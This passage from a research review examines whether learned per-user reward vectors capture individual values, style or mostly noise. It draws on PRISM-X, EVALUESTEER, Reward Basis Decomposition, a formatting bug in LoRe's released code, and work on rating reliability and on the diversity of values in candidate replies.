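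Models can also exaggerate people's weak stylistic preferences, so a strong preference in a trained model doesn't prove an equally strong one in its users. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), researchers rewrote replies to add one feature at a time and compared people's choices with those of models. Reward models favoured jargon and vague statements much more than people did, but their preference for structured replies was closer to people's. Language models acting as judges chose sycophantic replies, which flatter the user or agree too readily, about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

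### The PRISM-X experiment

PRISM should be a hard test for the claim that user vectors mostly capture style, because Kirk and colleagues focused it on subjects where people's values differ and kept the replies short. If user vectors learned from any public dataset capture values, those learned from PRISM are good candidates.

PRISM-X tested such vectors on the people whose choices had produced them. In September 2025, about 22 months after the original study, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 participants from 52 countries. Each compared four models without knowing which was which:

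- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with only the generic preference training that its developer, Meta, had given it.
- The pooled model was the same model after further training on all the PRISM choices together, with no information about who had made them.
- The personalized model had the same further training plus a learned embedding for each user, which mixed ten shared blocks of soft tokens, so ten weights set one participant apart from another.
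- The prompted model received a written description of the participant, either their demographics or a fuller profile by GPT-4o. Half of the participants saw a version with 70 billion parameters.

Participants held four conversations: one on any subject, one about their values, one about something controversial and one about their emotional wellbeing. The training data had no conversations of the wellbeing kind. Participants wrote an opening message, saw one reply from each of four models and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and said what they would pay for each.

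The table gives the main results. Each odds figure is a multiple of the base model's odds, where odds are the probability of being chosen divided by the probability of not being chosen. The "adjusted" columns come from regressions that hold reply length constant.

| Model | Chosen first | Odds of first choice | Adjusted | Rating compared with base | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 31.8% | 1.46 | 1.14 | +5.78 | +3.26 |
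| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.31 | 1.02 | +4.33 | +2.54 |
| Base | 22.0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | 0.98 | −3.61 | −1.96 |

Both tuned models, personalized and pooled, clearly beat the base model, but personalization added little. The difference between the two was borderline significant for first choices (p = 0.054 after correction for multiple tests) and not significant for rankings after the full conversations. On ratings, the personalized model scored 1.46 points higher out of 100, a small but significant difference, and participants would have paid ten cents a week more for it.

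Reply length explains much of the tuned models' gains. With the other measured traits of the replies held constant, each additional 100 characters in a first reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57, enough to raise an average one-in-four chance to about 34%. First replies averaged 355 characters from the two tuned models, 306 from the base model and 262 from the prompted one. At that rate, the tuned models' 49 extra characters over the base model would multiply the odds by about 1.25, which accounts for most of the pooled model's 1.31. Length also explains why written profiles seemed to do harm, since the prompted model's disadvantage on first choices vanished once the regression accounted for its shorter replies.

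These replies were short, so 100 characters was about a third of a reply. Adding 100 characters would probably matter less in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, where replies were typically 950 characters long. This may partly explain why the two studies found effects of different strengths.

### What survives the control for length

The main evidence against a pure length explanation comes from the same experiment. With length held constant, the personalized model still had 1.14 times the base model's odds of being chosen first, while the pooled model's advantage nearly disappeared. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the user embeddings encode "latent preferences beyond verbosity" that people cannot put into words and that don't match demographic groups.

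That is possible, but the margin is small. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.14 runs from 1.00 to 1.29, and it overlaps heavily with the pooled model's, which runs from 0.89 to 1.16. In the final rankings, both models had the same adjusted advantage over the base model, 1.19. Comparing the personalized model with the base model also credits the user embeddings with effects that training on PRISM had for all users. Only the gap between the personalized and pooled models could reflect individual preferences.

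The regression adjustment also removes only the taste for length that participants share, because it estimates one effect of length for all of them. Suppose that half of them like long replies and half like short ones, and that the personalized model gives each half what it likes. Its average length could then match the pooled model's, as it did in PRISM-X. The adjustment would leave its whole lead in place, even though the user embeddings contained nothing except a taste for length. Survey psychologists have worked on related problems when using regression to control for answering style, and they also need to consider whether an effect is the same for everyone.

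Style also includes much more than length. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the models' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. The tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two models on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting as a friend rather than a tool) and 0.46 higher on specificity (concrete detail suited to the user), but 0.11 lower on opinionatedness. With length held constant, participants' ratings were 4.88 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.25 higher for sycophancy and 1.11 higher for relationship-seeking. Opinionatedness made no difference.

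Multiplying the increase in each trait by the rating gain associated with it gives about four rating points for the three traits together. The same method adds almost two points for the tuned models' longer conversations. The tuned models' average lead over the base and prompted models was about seven points, so length and the three traits could account for most of it. This estimate is rough and based on correlations, and some other feature of the replies may have caused both the trait scores and the ratings. But it leaves little of the population-wide lead to attribute to values.

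Not all of these traits are presentation style. Relationship-seeking is largely a matter of tone, but specificity is partly about content. Sycophancy can be mistaken for knowledge of a person's values. If one participant writes that the family is the foundation of society and another writes the opposite, a model that agrees with everyone will give each of them an equally satisfying reply that fits their values, without having stored anything about either person.

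Kirk and colleagues also tested whether the advantage of tuning changed with the subject of the conversation, and found no significant difference on any measure of preference, even for emotional wellbeing. This is more consistent with a model that had learned to write longer, warmer and more specific replies than with one that had learned people's values. However, these tests compared each model with the base model, so they measure the effects of PRISM training in general. They could easily have missed a small individual effect confined to contested subjects.

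PRISM-X does not examine what its learned user embeddings contain, for example by testing which kinds of reply each one makes more likely. The only embeddings its appendices analyse are those of conversations and written preference statements. No participant talked to a model that was using someone else's embedding, which would have shown whether it mattered whose embedding the model used.

### Stable tastes and simulated users

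PRISM-X also shows that preferences about how an AI system behaves can last. This weakens the argument that a vector which still works on new topics must have captured something lasting, and therefore values. When participants reread the instructions they had written for an ideal AI system in 2023, 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. From those instructions, Kirk and colleagues extracted six main dimensions on which people differed: brevity, factual reliability, civility, neutrality, content restrictions and human warmth. Brevity, civility and warmth concern the manner of a reply. Neutrality and content restrictions are closer to values, but they concern what an AI system should do, and someone's position on them is weak evidence of whether she is attached to tradition or to equality.

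The experiment also included participants simulated by GPT-4o, which matters because many results come from such users. Given a participant's profile and that participant's own four conversations, GPT-4o picked their favourite model 40.1% of the time. This fell to 32.3% when it held its own conversations instead. Guessing would give 25%, and participants' own ratings agreed with their top-ranked model 68.8% of the time. The simulated users still ordered the four models almost as people did overall, and they rewarded length, specificity and sycophancy about as much. GPT-4o reproduced the tastes that most people share far better than those of a given person. High win rates with simulated users, such as PReF's, are therefore weak evidence about what a real person's vector would capture.

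### EVALUESTEER and conflicts between values and style

In PRISM-X, values and style varied together in whatever way the models happened to write. *EVALUESTEER* varies them separately, using the four poles of the Inglehart–Welzel map for values and four pairs of styles: verbose or concise, hard or easy to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold. It combines 18 value profiles, based on real answers to the World Values Survey, with all 16 combinations of styles to create 288 artificial users.

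For each of 24 prompts from PRISM, GPT-4o wrote two answers that leaned toward opposite sides of a survey question without mentioning it. The researchers then produced versions of each answer in the different styles. Each combination of user, prompt and style pair yielded six comparisons between answers that differed in values, style or both, for a total of 288 × 24 × 4 × 6 = 165,888 comparisons. Four general language models acting as judges and two reward models trained to score answers had to pick the one that would suit the user.

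When the prompt contained a complete profile, with about 200 statements of values and four of style, models chose correctly less than 75% of the time at best. When it contained only the statements relevant to the comparison, accuracy exceeded 99%. The study's design explains some of that gap, because the researchers had kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly when given the relevant statements. Still, the drop shows that the models had trouble finding the relevant value among many irrelevant ones. They don't have this difficulty with a preference for concise replies, because it applies to every prompt.

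The most relevant comparisons paired a reply that matched the user's values in the wrong style with one that had the right style but fitted the user's values less well. When the prompt didn't indicate whether to prioritise values or style, all six models favoured style. The average gap was 32.83 percentage points, with models choosing the reply in the right style about two times out of three, and the largest gap was 46.6 points. To check whether this was because there were 200 value statements and only four style statements, the researchers repeated the test with four of each, including at least one relevant value, and the models still favoured style.

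The models in *EVALUESTEER* read each profile as text, so the benchmark measures how models act on preferences that are stated explicitly. It does not show which preferences a vector would learn from 20 or 50 comparisons, though the same kind of crossed pairs could test a learned vector directly.

The comparison also favored style. The rewriting instructions asked for maximum contrast in style, and the verbose replies averaged 218 words, compared with 49 for the concise ones. The researchers acknowledge that the reply that fit a user's values less well was sometimes only more neutral, as on abortion. By the reasoning about Δ² above, a large difference in style should often override a mild difference in values, even in a model that weights the two equally. Because the users were artificial, nobody can say which reply they would have wanted.

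Statements about values improved the accuracy of the language-model judges more than statements about style did, though this may be partly because four of the benchmark's six comparisons depended on values. When the prompt included values, letting GPT-4.1-Mini reason in writing before it chose added another 5–6%. The two trained reward models did better with statements about style. These models are perhaps more like a user vector, which usually works on the embeddings of a frozen model, without a step for reasoning about how a belief applies to a new question.

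All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may handle the conflict differently. In *PRIMEAPE*, published in November 2026, the judge models favored longer replies by an average of 4.7 points more than people did. The gap ranged from 11.3 points more for GPT-4o-mini to about two points less for Qwen2.5-7B, so the bias varies by model. That comparison did not test what happens when a preference for length conflicts with a user's values.

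### Shared tastes and individual tastes

Most of this evidence is about tastes that people share, which belong in the population direction rather than in the per-user deviation. The style account is well supported as a description of what preference training learns overall, but it explains the differences between users' vectors only if people's stylistic tastes differ enough to show in a few dozen choices from each user.

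Groups seem to differ in the style they prefer. Kirk and colleagues report that *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found that Reddit users favour informal replies while PRISM participants dislike them. The evidence that individuals differ is weaker. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), annotators agreed less about which of two texts had the better style (0.641) than about which had the better content (0.779). But they were judging which text was closer to a given author's style, so the disagreement may reflect the difficulty of that judgment more than any difference in taste.

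*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked language models separately for each of 115 frequent users of Chatbot Arena. The average correlation between these personal rankings and the overall ranking was only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores, but 0.43 when the same votes were scored with Elo ratings, a system from chess. Users had asked 59 different questions on average and had 20 models to rank, so a good part of the apparent variety in their rankings is probably noise. The study also links rankings to the style of users' own messages, but it doesn't show that people who write tersely want terse replies.

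The PRISM-X data could partly settle this. The original study recorded which replies each participant chose in 2023, and the follow-up recorded what the personalized model wrote for the same person two years later. If the model wrote shorter first replies for people who had tended to choose shorter ones, after controlling for what they asked, their embeddings must have stored an individual preference for brevity, as the soft tokens did in Li and colleagues' simulation. If it wrote at the same length for everyone, the preference for length in PRISM-X would be part of the population direction, and something else would have to explain the personalized model's small advantage.

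## The case that user vectors hold little about the individual

Training produces a user vector whether or not there is anything to learn about the user. If someone picked replies by tossing a coin, training on twenty choices would still produce a vector of eight numbers that fit those choices better than chance. The values account and the style account both assume that whatever distinguishes a real user's vector from other people's would stay much the same if she made a new set of choices.

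The third answer is that current data don't support the assumption that user vectors hold much about the individual. The vectors share a population-wide direction that predicts choices fairly well, but each user's deviation from it may be mostly noise. If so, it is too early to ask whether the deviations reflect values or style.

### Removing the deviations

The main evidence comes from Reward Basis Decomposition, a method introduced by Eldagla and colleagues. It jointly fits a basis V, shared weights w̄ and a deviation δ_u for each user, whose weights are then w_u = w̄ + δ_u. Training maximizes the likelihood of all users' pooled choices, subject to two penalties. The penalty λ_pop‖Vw̄‖² limits the size of the population direction, and λ_δ times the average of ‖Vδ_u‖² over users limits the deviations. Because the penalties are separate, researchers can restrain the deviations without weakening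 the population direction.

For Community Alignment, the researchers used 200 English-language users with at least 50 usable pairs each and a median of 225. They held out whole conversation turns for testing, so no reply could appear in both the training and test data. The embeddings came from a frozen reward model with eight billion parameters, which predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices by itself. Reward Basis Decomposition raised this by 3.0 percentage points.

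They then set every δ_u to zero, leaving the same population direction for everyone. Accuracy changed by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, or less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the whole improvement over the base model had come from the shared direction. The ± figure is the spread across repeated fits, so it understates the uncertainty from studying only 200 people.

One possible explanation is that the penalty shrank the deviations too much, so Eldagla and colleagues refitted the model with λ_δ from 0 to 16. Even with no penalty, the deviations contributed −0.0012 ± 0.0024. They also found no gain from personalization among the users with the most data, either the 141 with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

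In a second experiment, the researchers fitted the model to 140 people, froze V and w̄, and learned only a deviation for each of 60 new users. This should favour the deviations, since each has only one person's choices to explain.

| Choices from each new user | Population direction alone | With a personal deviation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.24 ± 1.29 |
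| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.14 ± 0.97 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.34 ± 0.36 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.53 ± 0.34 |

Adapting to the individual never helped. With five or ten choices it seems to have hurt slightly, as expected if the individual deviations were fitting noise. The population direction beat the base model by 2.9 points on new people, almost exactly its advantage on the people used to fit it.

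The researchers also compared each user's own direction with a randomly chosen user's. Both directions contain the same common tastes, so only the difference in accuracy reflects anything personal. That difference was about 0.00 on both PRISM and Community Alignment.

The PRISM result is the weaker of the two because the analysis kept all 1,029 users in its training split, no matter how few choices they had made, and PRISM has about a tenth as much data per user as the Community Alignment sample.

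### Planted preferences

A method that could not detect individual preferences would give the same results, so Eldagla and colleagues planted some preferences and checked whether the method could recover them.

The first check used 60 artificial users, each of whom liked a few concepts from a set of ten and disliked a few others. All of them judged the same pool of 1,200 replies. If each user had judged only replies written for them, a single shared direction could have predicted their choices by separating tailored replies from the rest. Users disagreed about which reply was better in 37% of the distinct pairs, so no shared direction could predict every user's choices. In one run, a single direction for all users correctly predicted 52.2% of held-out choices, while users' own directions predicted 91.1%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate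 than another user's.

For the second check, the researchers kept PRISM's real embeddings and used only 15 pairs per user. They picked a direction in the embedding space, removed any existing preference along it, and then planted a preference for that direction in one group of users and the opposite preference in another. They tried a random direction, one that stood for confidence, and one that stood for fluency. A strength of 0.5 means the planted signal was half as long as the median distance between the embeddings of two real replies.

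| Planted direction | Strength | Full model | One direction for everyone | User's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 53.9% | 57.3% | 54.2% |
| Random | 0.5 | 82.7% | 57.3% | 87.7% |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 82.8% | 57.4% | 88.6% |
| Fluency | 0.5 | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.8% |

The full model's accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83, so 15 choices per person can be enough when people differ strongly along one direction. When no difference was planted, users' own directions did about three points worse than the common one.

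These checks show the method works, but the planted preferences were very strong. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector has a component of about 1/64 of its length along any given axis, so a signal half the vector's length is about 32 times what chance would produce. This is only a rough guide, because real embedding differences are not spread evenly over the space, but it suggests that a real preference could be far weaker than the planted ones. The only other planted strength with published results was eight times greater. The experiments therefore do not show how weak a preference the method could detect.

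Half the users also shared each planted direction, so the model could learn it from many people. A preference that only one person holds would be harder to find. Even among the 60 artificial users, the method matched only about half to their own planted direction.

### LoRe's reported accuracy and its correction

LoRe had seemed to provide strong evidence of individual preferences in real choices. Bose and colleagues split 1,286 PRISM participants into two equal groups, using one to learn the basis and treating the other as new users. With fewer than four examples per person on average, LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices in both groups, while a single reward model trained on the same embeddings predicted 62.5%. A gain of 8.5 points from so little data would be hard to explain if the deviations in user vectors held no information about the individual.

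Eldagla and colleagues found an error in the code released with LoRe. The code stored each chosen reply as text but each rejected reply as a list, so the rejected replies reached the reward model with the brackets, quotation marks and commas that Python uses to print a list. A model could therefore identify the preferred reply from the punctuation. The test data had the same flaw, so testing on held-out choices did not expose it.

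The released code gave a held-out accuracy of about 0.98, which fell to about 0.59, level with the base reward model, when both replies were formatted the same way. The formatting mismatch had also ruined the basis, because every column converged on the direction that separated clean text from printed lists. In LoRe, each user's weights sum to one, so identical columns give every user the same reward function, whatever their weights.

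The figure of 0.98 comes from this rerun, not LoRe's original publication. Eldagla and colleagues say private correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates that the error also affected the published accuracies, but it is unclear by how much. They also fixed a second bug, which had made the code use part of an internal layer instead of the pretrained reward direction. On Community Alignment, the corrected LoRe reached 99.5% accuracy on its training pairs but only 61% on test pairs, about three points below the base model. It had memorized the training choices and learned little that carried over to new ones.

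Correctly formatted data can contain subtler cues of this kind. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained ordinary reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset and compared how well they predicted each pair when it was in the training data and when it was not. In PRISM, the reward models' performance depended most on which language model had written each reply. In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these people had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and they did not differ from other participants in English proficiency or the topics they discussed.

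Although these reward models had no user vectors, a vector trained on the same data could learn to separate one recruitment wave from another. The resulting improvement in accuracy would look like knowledge of individuals.

### How consistently people rate and choose

Some of the noise may come from users. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the responses used to train language models do not reflect a genuine preference. They draw on survey research into "non-attitudes", the answers people give to be cooperative when they have no opinion.

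PRISM contains 683 cases in which the same person rated replies to two nearly identical prompts. In 136 of them, or 20%, the ratings differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. The 20% figure overstates how unstable people's ratings are, because only 65 of the 136 cases involved identical replies. In most of the others, participants rated different texts and may have liked one better. A broader check found a rate of 55% among about 44,000 pairs. Those pairs were matched by prompt and didn't require the same reply, so they probably include many replies that participants rated side by side, where a 15-point gap would be an ordinary preference.

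Requiring the same prompt, reply and model left 44 exact repeats, with an average difference of 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these by hand:

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A routine reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 by one person |
| Constructed preference, formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
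| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's question, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, rated 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected these 44 cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the 57% they classed as non-attitudes is a share of the inconsistent repeats and does not measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole. Only four of the 44 concerned value-laden subjects, while 18 were greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, and people with no settled opinion about a chatbot's greeting may still have one about religion.

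In PluriHarms, a second dataset that is more relevant to contested judgments, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues examined three pairs of prompts in which both prompts made the same request in different words. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. Most judgments were therefore fairly stable, but a minority depended heavily on wording.

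Unstable ratings also matter less for a user vector than they might seem to, because the vector is learned from comparisons. Someone in a generous mood may rate every reply ten points higher without changing which ones they prefer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a more direct test of whether comparisons are stable, in which ten people compared the same pairs of replies again after three days. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% where they had originally called one reply much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

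This gives a rough limit on how accurately any model could predict such choices. If a person picks their usual favourite from a pair with probability p each time, independently of their earlier choice, their two choices agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. A model that always predicted the favourite would then be right 80% of the time. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, and those replies differed mainly in their use of personal information. But 80% is well above the 60–70% that models typically reach on PRISM and Community Alignment, so inconsistent choices alone probably don't explain why the deviations add nothing.

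### Reliability and attenuation

Psychologists call a measure of individual differences reliable if it ranks people consistently. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, express reliability as a ratio:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions).

Reliability therefore falls when measurement error grows or when people become more alike. This produces the paradox in the title. In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word is printed, and nearly everyone is slower when the word names a different colour. Experiments consistently find this effect partly because its size varies so little between people, which also makes it a poor way to tell them apart. User vectors could have the same problem. A taste that almost everyone shares gives a strong population direction and leaves little variation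 for individual deviations to capture.

Low reliability weakens every correlation with the measure. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, give the standard attenuation formula:

r_observed = r_true · √(rel_x · rel_y).

Here r_true is the correlation that error-free measures would show, and rel_x and rel_y are the reliabilities of the two actual measures.

The formula shows how noise could make the vectors appear to reflect style better than values even when the true relationships are equally strong. In the earlier example, a user judged 20 pairs that differed in length but only two that differed in their attitude to tradition, so the error variance was 0.2 for her weight on length and 2 for her weight on tradition. If people's true weights have a variance of 1, the reliabilities are 1/1.2 = 0.83 for length and 1/3 = 0.33 for tradition. Researchers might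 compare these weights with questionnaires about the same two preferences, each with a reliability of 0.8. If both true correlations were 0.6, the observed correlation would be 0.6 × √(0.83 × 0.8) = 0.49 for length but only 0.6 × √(0.33 × 0.8) = 0.31 for tradition. If the weights had a reliability of zero, both observed correlations would be zero.

Anyone who wants to know what a deviation contains should therefore measure its reliability first, for example by fitting one deviation to each half of a person's choices. Comparing the two vectors directly can be misleading, so it seems better to compare the scores they give to the same replies. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.372, which suggests they were quite different. Yet their scores for held-out pairs had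 a correlation of 0.92, and they predicted the second half's choices almost equally well (67.0% and 67.2%). Two vectors can differ greatly along directions in which actual replies hardly vary, with little effect on the scores.

The same researchers report that users' complete directions were about as stable across repeated fits as the population direction, and conclude that the deviations contain no reproducible signal about the individual. But the population direction makes up most of each complete direction, so comparing the deviations alone would be a stricter test.

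### Concept vectors and the model that generates them

The other measure in the formula can also be unreliable. Researchers often interpret a direction by comparing it with concept vectors. To make a concept vector, they have a language model write pairs of replies that differ in a single quality, such as confidence, and then average the differences between the paired replies' embeddings. Eldagla and colleagues compared the Community Alignment population direction with 11 such vectors, made from text written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. It aligned more closely than random directions would with seven of them, including confidence, fluency and formatting, but not with the other four, which included "values".

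This seems to support the style account only weakly, at least for the population direction. The "values" and "safety" vectors had a cosine of 0.98, so the "values" vector hardly measured values separately from safety. The alignments were also tiny, with absolute cosines of 0.08 or less.

The vectors also depended on which model had written the text. The researchers regenerated the text for six concepts with a second model, using the same instructions. The average cosine between the two versions of a concept was 0.67. For "repetition" it was −0.25, so the same direction could appear to favour repetition under one version and oppose it under the other. Splitting one model's text in half gave two vectors with a cosine of about 0.95, so a concept vector can look reliable within one model's text and still change considerably with another's. Eldagla and colleagues recommend naming the model that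 wrote the text or averaging over several models. The same caution would apply to labelling a user's deviation as "traditional" or "formal".

### Replies to the null result

Eldagla and colleagues limit their conclusion to what their method can recover from these data. One reason to keep it that narrow is that all their embeddings came from one frozen reward model, trained to give each reply a single score for all users. That model may have discarded information that distinguishes one person's preferences from another's. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that giving reward models a profile of the user helped with some base models but not others, so a different model might also change the result here.

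The experiments cover only two datasets, and another analysis of Community Alignment suggests the opposite. The small gain from personalization in PRISM-X is some evidence that user embeddings can store something about the individual. That system adjusted the language model's own input, which gives it more ways to represent a preference than a fixed direction in another model's embedding space. A single direction may not describe the taste of a person who likes short answers to factual questions and long answers to personal ones.

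More choices per user would help if they involved the preference in question. In the example above, raising the number of pairs about tradition from two to eight would increase the reliability of that weight from 0.33 to 0.67. Users with 250 pairs showed no gain, which is evidence that the problem is not simply a shortage of data, but there were only 37 such users, and few of their pairs may have involved any particular value.

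Average accuracy can also hide a preference that matters only occasionally. If a user's deviation raised accuracy by 0.10 on the pairs that involve tradition, and those were one pair in fifty, overall accuracy would rise by 0.002. Eldagla and colleagues could easily have missed a gain that small, because accuracy varied by about as much between runs when they set the deviations to zero. If one pair in ten involved tradition, the gain would be 0.01, and they would probably have noticed it.

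The null result is stronger evidence against strong individual tastes in style than against individual values. Style can affect almost any comparison, so if some users clearly preferred long replies and others short ones, removing their deviations should have reduced accuracy. Either people's tastes in style differ little, or the replies in Community Alignment seldom differed in ways that would reveal those tastes. Users there also showed almost no shared preference for length, since the reply with more words won only 50.8% of 66,540 held-out comparisons. The test could have missed individual values if the compared replies seldom differed in values.

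## Whether the replies users choose between differ in values

A user vector can capture a user's attachment to tradition only if she sometimes chooses between replies that differ in how traditional they are. If both replies are equally secular, her choice gives no information about how much she values tradition. Training then attributes her choice to whatever did differ, which may be the tone or the layout.

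The three answers disagree on this point. If a vector contains no trace of a user's values, her values may not have affected her choices, or the replies she chose between may not have differed in values. The vector can look the same in either case, so telling the two apart requires examining the replies.

### What people prefer and what models write

Zhang and colleagues compared the values in models' replies with the values people choose. They used the polling company YouGov to survey nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. These participants are separate from the annotators of the Community Alignment dataset. Each participant saw 20 of 60 prompts about everyday chatbot uses, such as writing help, travel tips or "Who were the Normans?". For each prompt, they chose among four replies of two or three sentences. The researchers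 had picked three of the replies by hand, one for each pole of a value dimension and one balanced between them. The fourth was the ordinary reply of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model. About 70% of the prompts used the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions.

People's scores varied widely within every country, but the five countries were similar overall. To score the models, the researchers sampled 20 replies to each prompt from each of 21 models and had GPT-4o compare them with the balanced reply that people had seen. The models' scores varied far less than people's. In English, nearly all the models scored as secular-rational and self-expressive, and only 41% of people's scores were at least as high as the lowest model's score on both dimensions. The models also tended toward these values in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less uniformly. In Hindi, some of them moved toward traditional and survival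 values.

The 41% figure depends on how the survey scored people. The scores leave out every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama reply, which happened 35% of the time in India and 61% in the United States. If the two dimensions had equal shares of the prompts, a typical American's score on each would be based on about three choices. Choosing at random among replies with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 would then produce averages with a standard deviation of about 0.24, so part of the spread between people is probably chance. The models' uniformity doesn't depend on these scores, and it matters more for what a user vector can learn.

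### Asking one model for diverse values

In most preference datasets, the candidate replies are sampled independently, from one model or several. Zhang and colleagues checked how often a set of four such replies to the survey prompts included each kind of value. Averaged over models, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional reply and 30% a survival-oriented one. They write that 60–80% of sets lacked such a reply, but these averages imply 85% and 70%. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably help.

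Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which drawing one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. They had a single model write all four replies in one call and told it that the replies should "represent diverse values". The instruction named no particular value, yet the share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented reply to 53%.

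They then tested whether this made values easier to learn. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate replies. A GPT-4o judge, in effect a simulated user with one value and no other preferences, chose the reply that best fitted that value, and they trained Llama models on its choices. When replies tied, the choice was arbitrary, so sets whose replies did not differ in the value added only noise. The table gives results for the eight-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. Each figure is how often the same judge preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's, so 50% means no improvement.

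| Value the judge favoured | One model, sampled independently | PRISM's original replies from 21 models | One model asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Asking one model for diverse values worked better than sampling 21 models independently. This held for nearly every combination of value, model and training method. An exception was survival values when the smaller model only read ten examples in its prompt, where the win rate was 42.8%.

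PRISM's own replies were of some use, since three of the four values moved the model by 6 to 13 points. But the judge applied one value to thousands of prompts, while a real participant has other preferences too and makes far fewer choices. The median PRISM participant had six conversations, and only the opening replies in each came from different models, so later replies had even less room to vary. If 15% of opening sets contained a traditional reply, as with the survey prompts, six conversations would include about one such set. PRISM's prompts were more contested, so the number may be higher, but it is unlikely to be enough to estimate one person's attachment to tradition.

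### Finding the differences between paired replies

Zhang and colleagues looked for values they had named in advance. *What's In My Human Feedback?*, by Movva and colleagues, introduces a method that needs no predefined list to find how the replies in a dataset differ.

The method subtracts the embedding of one reply from the embedding of the other and trains a sparse autoencoder on these differences. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input and reconstruct it from the compressed version. Here the compressed version has 32 numbers, called features, of which only about four are non-zero for an average pair. This restriction makes each feature more likely to correspond to one recognizable kind of difference. A feature is positive if the first reply has more of some quality, negative if the second has more, and zero if the pair does not differ in it.

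GPT-5 then reads five pairs of replies with large values of a feature and writes a short description of how the replies differ, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the smaller model's judgments correlate with the feature's values. The steps so far don't use people's choices, so they produce a list of the preferences that a dataset could measure.

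The last step is a logistic regression that finds which features predict the choices:

P(first reply chosen) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γℓ).

Here z_j is the value of feature j, ℓ is the difference in word count between the replies, and α is a constant. The weight β_j measures how strongly the feature predicts choices between replies of equal length. It is a correlation, and Movva and colleagues caution that the feature may not have caused the choice.

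AUC measures how well the features predict users' choices. It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random pair in which the first reply won than to a random pair in which it lost, so guessing gives 0.5. On Community Alignment, the features reached 0.687, compared with 0.769 for a reward model trained on the full text, so they capture much but not all of what is predictable. The features also fit the reasons people gave for their choices. Of 5,000 annotators' explanations, 60.4% mentioned at least one of the features active in that pair, while 33.3% mentioned at least one of four inactive features chosen at random.

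### What varies in PRISM and in Community Alignment

People in both datasets were asked to talk to the model about something that mattered to them or represented their values, but the replies they received differed in other ways. The table shows some of the features that Movva and colleagues list for each dataset. For each feature, it gives the share of pairs that differ in it and how much having it changes a reply's chance of winning, with length held equal.

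| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Pairs that differ | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Informative answer, not a refusal or brief acknowledgment | 23% | +44 points |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | 20% | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, on-topic discussion of religion | 6% | +9 |
| PRISM | Substantive information in answer to a prompt on abortion | 4% | +11 |
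| Community Alignment | Prose, not lists | 16% | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasis on sustainability | 13% | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Cultural or spiritual reflections, not practical details | 27% | −25 |
| Community Alignment | Traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | 20% | +17 |

PRISM's paired replies differ mainly in style, tone and refusal. None of its 23 features separates two positions on an issue. Those about abortion, religion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict record whether a reply engages with the subject, not which side it favours. A longer list might have included rarer differences, since allowing 128 features instead of 32 on Community Alignment raised the number of distinct ones from 24 to 72. Still, PRISM seems much better at showing whether someone wants a chatbot to offer opinions than at showing which opinions they share. The stylistic gains in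 PRISM-X may therefore reflect the replies available in 2023 as much as what participants cared about.

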